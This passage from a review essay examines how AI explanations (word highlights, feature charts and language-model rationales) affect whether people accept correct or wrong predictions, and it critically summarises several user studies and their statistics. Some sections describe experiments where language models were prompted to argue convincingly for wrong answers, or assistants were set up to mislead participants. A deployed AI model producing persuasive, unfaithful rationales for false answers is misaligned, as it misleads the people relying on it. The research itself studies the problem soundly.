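Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so some of the harm in the second row may have come from the predictions themselves. The similar examples provide a partial check on this, because participants saw predictions with them too and did about as well on the model's errors as they had alone. But only 13 people judged biographies, and Chen, Liao and colleagues ask readers to look at the trends rather than the exact significance levels.

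### Noticing a bad reason and following it anyway

In 10 of the 17 cases where a participant was right about a biography and the model was wrong, the participant gave up the correct answer after seeing the highlights. In three of these, the participant admitted having only a weak opinion, and in another three, the highlights seemed convincing. In the other four, the participant disagreed with the highlights, for example because the marked words seemed meaningless, but followed the model anyway.

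Those are only four cases, but they limit what we can expect from the theory. The readers compared the model's reasons with their own, as the theory requires, and found a mismatch, but doing so did not help them. They may have thought that the model knew something they did not, or that its answer could be right even if its explanation was poor.

Other readers found ways to make sense of the model's reasons. One participant saw the prediction "professor" with medical words highlighted, realised that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted both the prediction and the explanation. Readers who think this way can discover a connection they had missed, but they can also excuse a model that relied on a shortcut.

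Highlights also affected how people read. One participant complained that the colours made them "think less", even when the marked words were uninformative. Another would "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the text. Someone who reads this way may never form their own opinion for a highlight to contradict. Others liked having their attention guided or said the colours helped them scan faster. Across both tasks, 11 people preferred highlights or charts to similar examples, but seven of them made better decisions with the examples.

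Participants rarely rejected a correct prediction because of its explanation. When they had answered correctly on their own and the model agreed, they abandoned the correct answer in two of 47 biography cases with highlights and four of 48 income cases with bar charts. Nobody did so when the explanation consisted of similar examples. Participants who switched did so mainly because they disagreed with some detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of an attribute. One participant objected that the weight for occupation was "not high enough". Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that people have opinions about which attributes matter but not about precisely how much, so numerical weights can provoke trivial objections.

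People more often failed to accept a correction. When they had been wrong about a biography and the model was right, they still answered wrongly in five of 18 cases with highlights. Most of these participants said the prediction conflicted with their opinion of the person's profession, so the highlighted words were probably not the main obstacle.

### Expectation violation

In psychology, an *expectation violation* is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether such mismatches explain why people lose trust in a system that makes errors. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for an office job, along with a system's score for each applicant's suitability. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. After each CV, participants gave their own score and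 rated how well the system's score matched their expectations and how much they trusted the system.

On five-point scales, expectation violation averaged 2.74 for accurate scores and 3.36 for inaccurate ones, while trust fell from 2.97 to 2.53. In the statistical analysis, expectation violation accounted for the entire fall in trust. Participants' own scores were also about 12 points further from the system's when the system was wrong, but expectation violation explained only about five of those points. Participants rated trust and expectation at the same time, so a person who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to call its score unexpected.

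Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each of five qualifications had raised or lowered the score. When a score was too low, the researchers lowered the bars as well, so that anyone comparing the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong. One chart, for example, showed an above-average final grade and fluent English lowering the applicant's score.

The researchers expected these charts to expose the errors, but they did not increase expectation violations. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. The charts also raised participants' sense that they understood the system, from 2.58 to 3.04. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation can be convincing. Participants may also have missed the contradiction because they read the bars without checking them against the CV.

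Participants also departed from the accurate scores, by about 15 points on average, which Hunsicker and colleagues interpret as too little trust. But the accurate scores were based on ratings by six psychology graduate students, so part of the gap could be reasonable disagreement about the applicants.

### Fitting the explanation to each reader

The experiments with income profiles and CVs showed every reader the same supposedly odd reasons. A more precise experiment would have each reader mark the important words in a text, then vary how much the highlights overlap with those marks while keeping the model's answer the same. No experiment on text seems to have done exactly this.

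*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing highlights that contradict the reader's own judgement. Participants used an AI's help to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. In the first experiment, which had 118 participants, some began with a small sample of reviews and either picked the words they considered relevant or criticised the AI's highlights. A separate model used their input to predict which words they would find relevant in new reviews, and the interface greyed out highlights they would probably disagree with.

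Lai and colleagues found evidence that people followed the AI's errors less often and made better decisions after this change, although highlights that match readers' own judgement more closely might be expected to make them too trusting. This is probably because greying out removes words from the highlights without adding any. If a classifier classifies a good film as bad because of "DVD", greying out that word may leave hardly any support for the verdict, so the reader can see how weak the case is. Highlighting "dull" instead would have hidden that weakness. Consistent with this explanation, the remaining words agreed better with the correct label than the full set of highlights did.

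Letting participants give their own input changed more than the overlap, however. They found the AI more useful but had more work to do, and Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefits to the chance to contribute. Their second experiment, with 161 participants, removed the effect of contributing by taking the input from a panel of similar users, but the highlights then reflected the panel's idea of relevant words rather than each reader's own.

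*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should mirror human reasoning, cites a 2024 study of melanoma diagnosis that measured how much the AI's explanations overlapped with each dermatologist's own. Dermatologists trusted the AI more when the overlap was greater, which fits the preference for aligned heat maps among the experts in Han and colleagues' experiment. The finding is only a correlation, though, and overlap may have been greatest for easy cases, where the dermatologists would have trusted the AI anyway.

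*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured people's values before varying the replies they read, but it studied moral advice. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers used each person's answers to work out which option their values favoured. Participants then read replies from three AI advisers and chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

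| Adviser's recommendation | Adviser's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option the participant's values favour | The participant's own values | 31% |
| The option the participant's values favour | The competing value | 29% |
| The other option | The participant's own values | 40% |

When two advisers made the same recommendation, matching reasons made a statistically insignificant difference of 1.9 percentage points (p = 0.54). The most popular adviser used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite choice. Park and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice may want to hear an alternative in terms they accept. The preference for this adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, some of which involved drafting messages or acting on their behalf.

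These dilemmas have no correct answer, and wanting to hear from an adviser differs from trusting it. The questionnaire also could not show what a participant would really have decided. Still, the result resembles the one for income profiles, where odd reasons lowered agreement with the model by only seven percentage points when the answer stayed the same. People seem to care more about what a system recommends than about why, at least when they can judge the recommendation for themselves.

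### Odd reasons for correct answers

When a model relies on a bad reason, a faithful highlight is a useful warning, and a more plausible one would hide the problem. But some reasons only look bad. Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate both cases with the word "Chicago", which was important to a model in research on detecting fake hotel reviews. Most people would assume that a city's name has no bearing on whether a review is honest. But crowd workers wrote the fake reviews in that dataset, and they were writing about Chicago hotels. People who invent a stay are less likely to give details such as the street or neighbourhood, so a general mention of the city can be a real clue. A reader who dismissed it would reject some correct predictions, though a developer would still have good reason to worry about using the same model for hotels in Boston.

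Highlights don't explain how the marked words support the verdict. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also dealt with fake reviews, readers often criticised highlights because they saw no logical connection between the two. One reader could not tell "what is a reason between all that highlight".

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how people respond to objectionable reasons for the same predictions. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. One group saw highlights from a classifier that used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlights from a classifier that used only words linked to gender, such as "husband" and "wife". A third group saw predictions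 without highlights. The researchers chose biographies on which both classifiers agreed, and kept the classifiers simple so that the highlights would be faithful.

People overrode the predictions 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlights marked gendered words than when they marked job-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. But the extra overrides were no more accurate, and the three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

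The mix of biographies helps explain this. Twelve of the 14 predictions fitted the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women, and six of those 12 were wrong. Someone who suspected bias and overrode stereotypical predictions at random would therefore have been right half the time. To do better, participants had to identify the wrong ones, and knowing that the classifier used gender did not help with that.

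The highlights did affect how errors were distributed between men and women. When the highlights marked gendered words, participants classified more women as professors, and the error rates for men and women moved closer together. When they marked job-related words, participants accepted more of the stereotypical errors, such as classifying men who were teachers as professors. The job-related highlights were both plausible and faithful, yet they made people less likely to resist biased predictions.

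An objectionable highlight is thus better evidence that a classifier is unreliable than that a single prediction is wrong. Participants had good reason to distrust a classifier that judges people's professions by their gender, but much less reason to think that any particular answer was wrong. The classifier agreed with a better one on the 14 selected biographies, though it might not on others.

A highlight can warn readers about a classifier only if they recognise what is wrong with the marked feature. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations helped people detect bias when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used another feature as a stand-in. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions.

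Experts can recognise more bad reasons but may also reject more correct answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 21% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 13% for crowd workers. The two groups did not differ significantly without the AI, so the tutors' extra errors probably came from how they used its advice. Highlights had no significant effect on these errors, but written reasoning reduced them.

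A mismatch can give a reader reason to doubt a prediction without giving her reason to reverse it. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that mismatches are more common when the model is wrong, and that seeing one should lower a reader's confidence in a negative verdict from 75% to 55%. If she has no opinion of her own and switches to "positive", she has only a 45% chance of being right. She would do better to keep the verdict, or to read the review and reverse the verdict only if her own reading is more reliable than the model.

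Chen, Feng and colleagues propose telling readers how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word. Their example is a note that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. A reader could then accept an odd clue that works without understanding why it does. But such a figure holds only for texts like those the developers tested. The DVD classifier might be very accurate on old reviews that mention "DVD", and then fail when a publisher reissues a catalogue of classic films on disc. Unlike the old accuracy figure, a faithful highlight on "DVD" would give readers reason to expect this failure.

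## Rationales written by language models

In most of the experiments so far, the reasons came from an attribution method, another person or the researchers. A language model can give a reason along with its answer. Attribution methods sometimes highlight something odd, such as a full stop or a city's name, which can make a reader suspicious. A language model's rationale is usually fluent and sensible, so readers lose some of these warning signs.

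A language model can also generate a rationale for any answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025) gave models a question and one possible answer, then prompted them to argue briefly that the answer was plausible, "no matter what". They used a separate prompt to request an argument that it was implausible. The rationales influenced how plausible people and other language models judged the answers to be.

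A language model can give a rationale by marking words in the input, which produces highlights like those in earlier sections, or by writing free text. A reader can compare marked words with the input, but free text may include outside facts, which she can check only if she knows the subject or looks them up.

### False accounts and false answers

Many papers describe the danger of these rationales as unfaithfulness, meaning that a rationale misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Experiments, however, mostly measure whether readers accept wrong answers. This is a separate problem, because a rationale can be faithful and still support a wrong answer.

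Suppose a language model has learned to treat the word "DVD" as a sign that a review is negative. It labels both "A dull story and a wasted cast, now on DVD" and "A masterpiece, at last on DVD" as negative because of that word.

| Review | Rationale for "negative" | Reports the real reason? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull story | The reviewer complains about the story and the cast | No | Yes |
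| Dull story | The film is out on DVD | Yes | Yes |
| Masterpiece | "At last" expresses impatience with the film | No | No |
| Masterpiece | The film is out on DVD | Yes | No |

The rationale about the story and the cast may lead a reader to trust the model with other reviews, while the rationale about impatience misleads her about the review itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model can faithfully explain a wrong prediction. An experiment that counts only the wrong predictions that readers accept cannot distinguish such an explanation from an invented one.

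The term "faithful" can be confusing because some papers define it without reference to what the model computed. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a rationale unfaithful if it is incorrect or does not match the answer. *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calls a rationale faithful if it defends the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

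### Marked words: highlighted facts

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that a language model produces itself. HoT stands for "highlighted chain of thought", a chain of thought being the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes out its steps with matching tags around the facts it takes from the question. The interface turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace each tagged fact in the answer back to the question.

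The model learns where to put the tags from eight worked examples in the prompt. These come from 15 examples that the researchers tagged by hand, marking a phrase if the question couldn't be answered without it. The tags therefore mark the phrases needed to answer a question, which may not be the ones the model uses.

To test the effect on readers, the researchers collected 60 correct and 60 incorrect responses to arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages. They made a plain copy of each response by deleting the tags. Each of 63 students judged whether ten responses were correct, seeing either only highlighted responses or only plain ones. They had two minutes per response and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

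| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per item | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Students' accuracy when the answer was right | 84% | 79% |
| Students' accuracy when the answer was wrong | 55% | 72% |

Students were faster with highlights and recognised slightly more of the right answers, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights. The responses were otherwise identical, so wording cannot explain the difference.

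The harm is better established than the gain in accuracy. Students varied widely. If the spreads the paper reports are standard deviations between students and the groups were about equal in size, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. The gain on right answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the student as having judged the answer "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

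Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, which is a much higher share than most users would meet. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate how accurate people would be at other error rates:

P = M × H₁ + (1 − M) × H₂

Here M is the share of questions the model answers correctly, H₁ is people's accuracy when the model is right, and H₂ is their accuracy when it is wrong. At the experiment's 50% error rate, the formula gives 70% with highlights and 76% without. The two results are equal when the model is right about 75% of the time, and above that level the result is higher with highlights.

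Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of about three percentage points across 17 benchmarks, most of which the models answered with at least 80% accuracy. They estimate a loss of about two points on a set of spatial questions that the models found harder. To make these estimates, they applied accuracy figures from two kinds of question to all 17 benchmarks. They also counted the models' higher accuracy when the prompt asked for tags as a benefit of highlighting.

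Overall accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. At the rates in the table, people with highlights would reject 140 right answers and accept 45 wrong ones. Without highlights, they would reject 191 right answers and accept 28 wrong ones. Highlights would therefore prevent about 51 needless rejections but lead people to accept 17 more wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, people would do better without highlights.

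Some of the errors students missed suggest how highlights mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted kicks of 46 and 19 yards and answered "two", but it did not highlight a third kick, of 37 yards, in a later sentence. A reader who follows the highlights finds two kicks and has no reason to look for another.

In other cases, the model highlighted all the right facts but made a mistake in the calculation. The colours show which facts entered a calculation, but not whether the calculation is right. In one problem, Arash has 90 yen for a festival that costs 420 yen, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model worked out the club's share as 84 yen but never subtracted it, so it gave the shortfall as 330 yen instead of 246. Another response multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

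Nguyen and colleagues measured attention in two Llama models but did not test whether the highlights were faithful. The tags drew a lot of attention, while the words inside them drew slightly less than the same words in untagged responses. Attention weights are weak evidence of what a model relies on, so these results reveal little about faithfulness. Brandl and Eberle tested marked words by masking them, but on other tasks and only for correct answers.

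More faithful highlights would not necessarily have helped the students. They accepted the answer to the football question even though the model may really have overlooked the third kick, in which case the highlights showed its mistake accurately. Nguyen and colleagues advise users to treat highlights as a tool for inspection, not as proof that an answer is right.

### Free text: convincing cases for wrong answers

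In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked language models to explain incorrect answers. The explanations made these answers look right to both people and language models acting as judges. Models often reframed the question or presented only the details that favoured the wrong answer. The researchers call this *adversarial helpfulness* because the model misleads users by doing what they ask.

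The model's explanation in that experiment was faulty because it argued for a false answer. It could not misreport the model's decision, because the researchers had assigned the answers, as Palta and colleagues did. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that *Arguments that Alter Minds* and *When AI Persuades*, by Fan, Zhang and Yuan, both found that explanations of wrong predictions often persuade people.

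*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how a language model's explanations affect people's fact-checking. Each of 80 crowd workers judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors tried to write statements that would fool other people. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim and asked for a verdict with a short explanation. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how accurate the workers were, depending on what they saw.

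| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

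When people caught an error, it was often because of the explanation. In 41% of these cases, they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim, which was true and written in flowery language, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, but then named a place in Massachusetts where he died and a cemetery in New York where he is buried. People would have found the same wrong verdict harder to reject if the explanation had been more consistent.

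No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone may have caused part of the over-reliance. Si and colleagues also did not test whether the explanations reflected how ChatGPT had reached its verdicts.

### Two measures of misplaced trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that saw only the answer. The study used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problems. Each saw eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

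Each of the five groups had 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's chain of thought, which the paper calls a *reasoning trace*, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments on both sides. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Accuracy |
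|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

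With a one-sided explanation, people accepted more of the wrong answers than with no explanation (58.0% versus 54.2%), but they also accepted many more of the right ones (74.0% versus 60.4%), so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. Since half of all the answers were wrong, this share was 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0) = 43.9% with a one-sided explanation and 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3% with no explanation, which was the worst result by this measure.

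False trust is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, and it depends on how often the model errs. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is the chance that a person accepts an answer when it is wrong, which is what over-reliance usually means.

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but these figures show that both reduced it by their own definition of false trust. The acceptance rate supports their claim for one-sided explanations but not for traces, because people accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers with traces as with no explanation.

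All of these differences on wrong answers may be due to chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of them. By the usual estimate of sample size, detecting a true difference between 58% and 47% would take more than 300 judgements per group. There is somewhat stronger evidence that traces and one-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers.

Participants also reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. The one-sided explanations came from a model that had not produced the answers and had no access to R1's computation, so they could have described R1's process only by coincidence. R1's traces may not be faithful either, but they came from the process that led to the answer.

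When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Palod and colleagues suggest that a helpful-looking trace persuades people that the answer is right. But people rated the trace only after judging the answer, so their judgment could also have influenced the rating. Someone who had just rejected an answer had little reason to call its trace helpful.

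### False steps and wrong predictions

A rationale can contain a mistake even when the answer is right. Sun and colleagues asked 68 people to check factual answers that came with step-by-step rationales. Each person saw three correct rationales and three with a deliberate flaw. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer, "no", is right in both versions, but the flawed rationale begins by placing Miami in California.

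People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the rationale was correct and 86% of the time when it was flawed. Their trust in the information also fell, from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5. Some said they checked the steps one by one, and many became wary when the reasoning did not fit the answer.

If the other questions were like the one about Miami, accepting the answer was the right decision, so the 86% does not show over-reliance, and the flaws made people reject more correct answers. The flaws still gave them a good reason to distrust the model in general, much as gendered highlights did in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment. Sun and colleagues also conclude that incorrect rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale would. However, every group was offered rationales, though some participants had to press a button to read them.

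A single sentence about confidence affected people's acceptance of answers more than a false step in the rationale did. People accepted 96% of the answers when the rationale ended by expressing certainty, 91% when it expressed neither certainty nor doubt, and 84% when it ended by expressing doubt. The researchers added these sentences to correct and flawed rationales alike, so they were unrelated to the rationales' quality.

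*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also planted errors in chains of reasoning. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed and trusted more tended to detect fewer errors. They were also poor at noticing omissions, perhaps because readers fill in missing steps themselves.

Mishra and colleagues studied rationales for wrong predictions. One model answered questions about common sense and elementary science. A separate language model, GPT-3.5, defended each answer and argued against the alternatives, so the rationales could hardly describe how the first model worked. In an earlier part of the study, which used only correct predictions, crowd workers preferred GPT-3.5's rationales to human-written ones in 67% of comparisons. They particularly valued the new information and the arguments against the other options.

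The experiment on trust had 22 participants, all from an industrial research lab. Each answered 15 questions, then saw the model's prediction and the rationale for it. The model was right 66% of the time for half of the participants and 90% of the time for the other half. Those with the weaker model had less confidence in the rationales and considered their source less reliable. They also thought less of the rationales than the other group did, even when they agreed with the prediction.

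Mishra and colleagues conclude that defending wrong predictions erodes people's trust in the rationales. But everyone saw a rationale with every prediction, so the errors alone could have had the same effect. The loss of trust was also reasonable, because the questions were easy enough for people to recognise most errors, and their trust fell when the model was worse, as it should. In Si and colleagues' study, participants could not easily recognise errors, and the explanations misled them.

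### When explanations improve decisions

Written explanations can also help people overcome a model's errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support on multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Based on the paper's figures, the AI was apparently right 60% of the time.

| Support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
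|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given the language model's explanations followed more of the correct predictions. They also recovered from more of the wrong ones, though still from fewer than half. They rated these explanations as clearer, so in this case the explanations people liked better went with better decisions.

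The kind of question may explain why these results differ from the fact-checking results. An LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, whereas checking a claim about a politician's grave requires outside knowledge. But the questions Nguyen and colleagues used also contained all the necessary facts, and highlights still led students to accept more errors. Those students already had the written steps and had to decide within two minutes, so the highlights, which sped them up, may have replaced some of the checking.

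Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't appear to help people make better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without meaningfully improving people's accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or the prediction alone. With persuasive explanations, decisions also took longer on average, and the time they took varied more.

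### Arguments on both sides and other remedies

Several studies tested ways to make readers less credulous. The most common is a *two-sided explanation*, in which a model argues both for and against an answer. In the fact-checking experiment, it raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims ChatGPT got right.

Two-sided explanations improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong often enough. They raise accuracy by 21 percentage points when the model's verdict is wrong and lower it by 14 when the verdict is right, so the model must be wrong more than 14 / (14 + 21) = 40% of the time. For the exam problems, the same calculation gives about 36%. Half of the exam answers were wrong, which favoured two-sided explanations. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, they would lower overall accuracy at these rates, though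 they might still be worth using where accepting an error would do serious harm.

Two details of the fact-checking experiment may have affected the result. People who saw both arguments did not see ChatGPT's verdict, so they had no recommendation to follow. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to argue for the side it was told to defend. In 27% of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they noted that both arguments pointed to the same answer. Readers would not have this clue if a model argued equally well for both sides.

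ChatGPT could argue convincingly for some false claims by changing a fact. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT repeated this rank in its supporting argument and gave his real rank, fifth, in its opposing one. A reader who didn't know Torre's rank could not tell which argument was right.

Arguments against a correct answer can lack substance. In one exam problem, R1 evaluated an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error, without identifying any that R1 had made. A reader who knows calculus could dismiss this, but others might take it as a real objection. People who said they knew the solution to a problem were accurate 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% of the time with arguments for and against the answer, although these figures come from few judgements.

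Showing the source material instead of an explanation also reduced over-reliance. Fact-checkers who read only the Wikipedia paragraphs correctly judged 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, nearly as many as with two-sided explanations. However, they took about a minute and a half longer per claim than people who read ChatGPT's explanation. Adding the paragraphs to that explanation raised accuracy on these claims from 35% to 43%, but the improvement was not significant.

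Another approach is to withhold rationales for predictions that are probably wrong. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times and took the most common answer. If that answer differed from the first model's prediction, the system gave no rationale. This flagged 58% of the wrong predictions on common-sense questions and 71% on science questions, compared with 52% and 66% when GPT-3.5 answered only once. These figures do not show how many correct predictions would also have lost their rationales, and nobody tested the effect on readers. The researchers warn that hiding rationales for likely errors could make the system seem more reliable than it is.

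Feedback helps people learn which assistant to believe, but slowly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false answers to scientific reasoning questions. When participants could find out whether the advice had been right, they came to rely more on an assistant with a good record than on one with a bad one. But after four consecutive errors, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time. Many recognised that it was unreliable but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.
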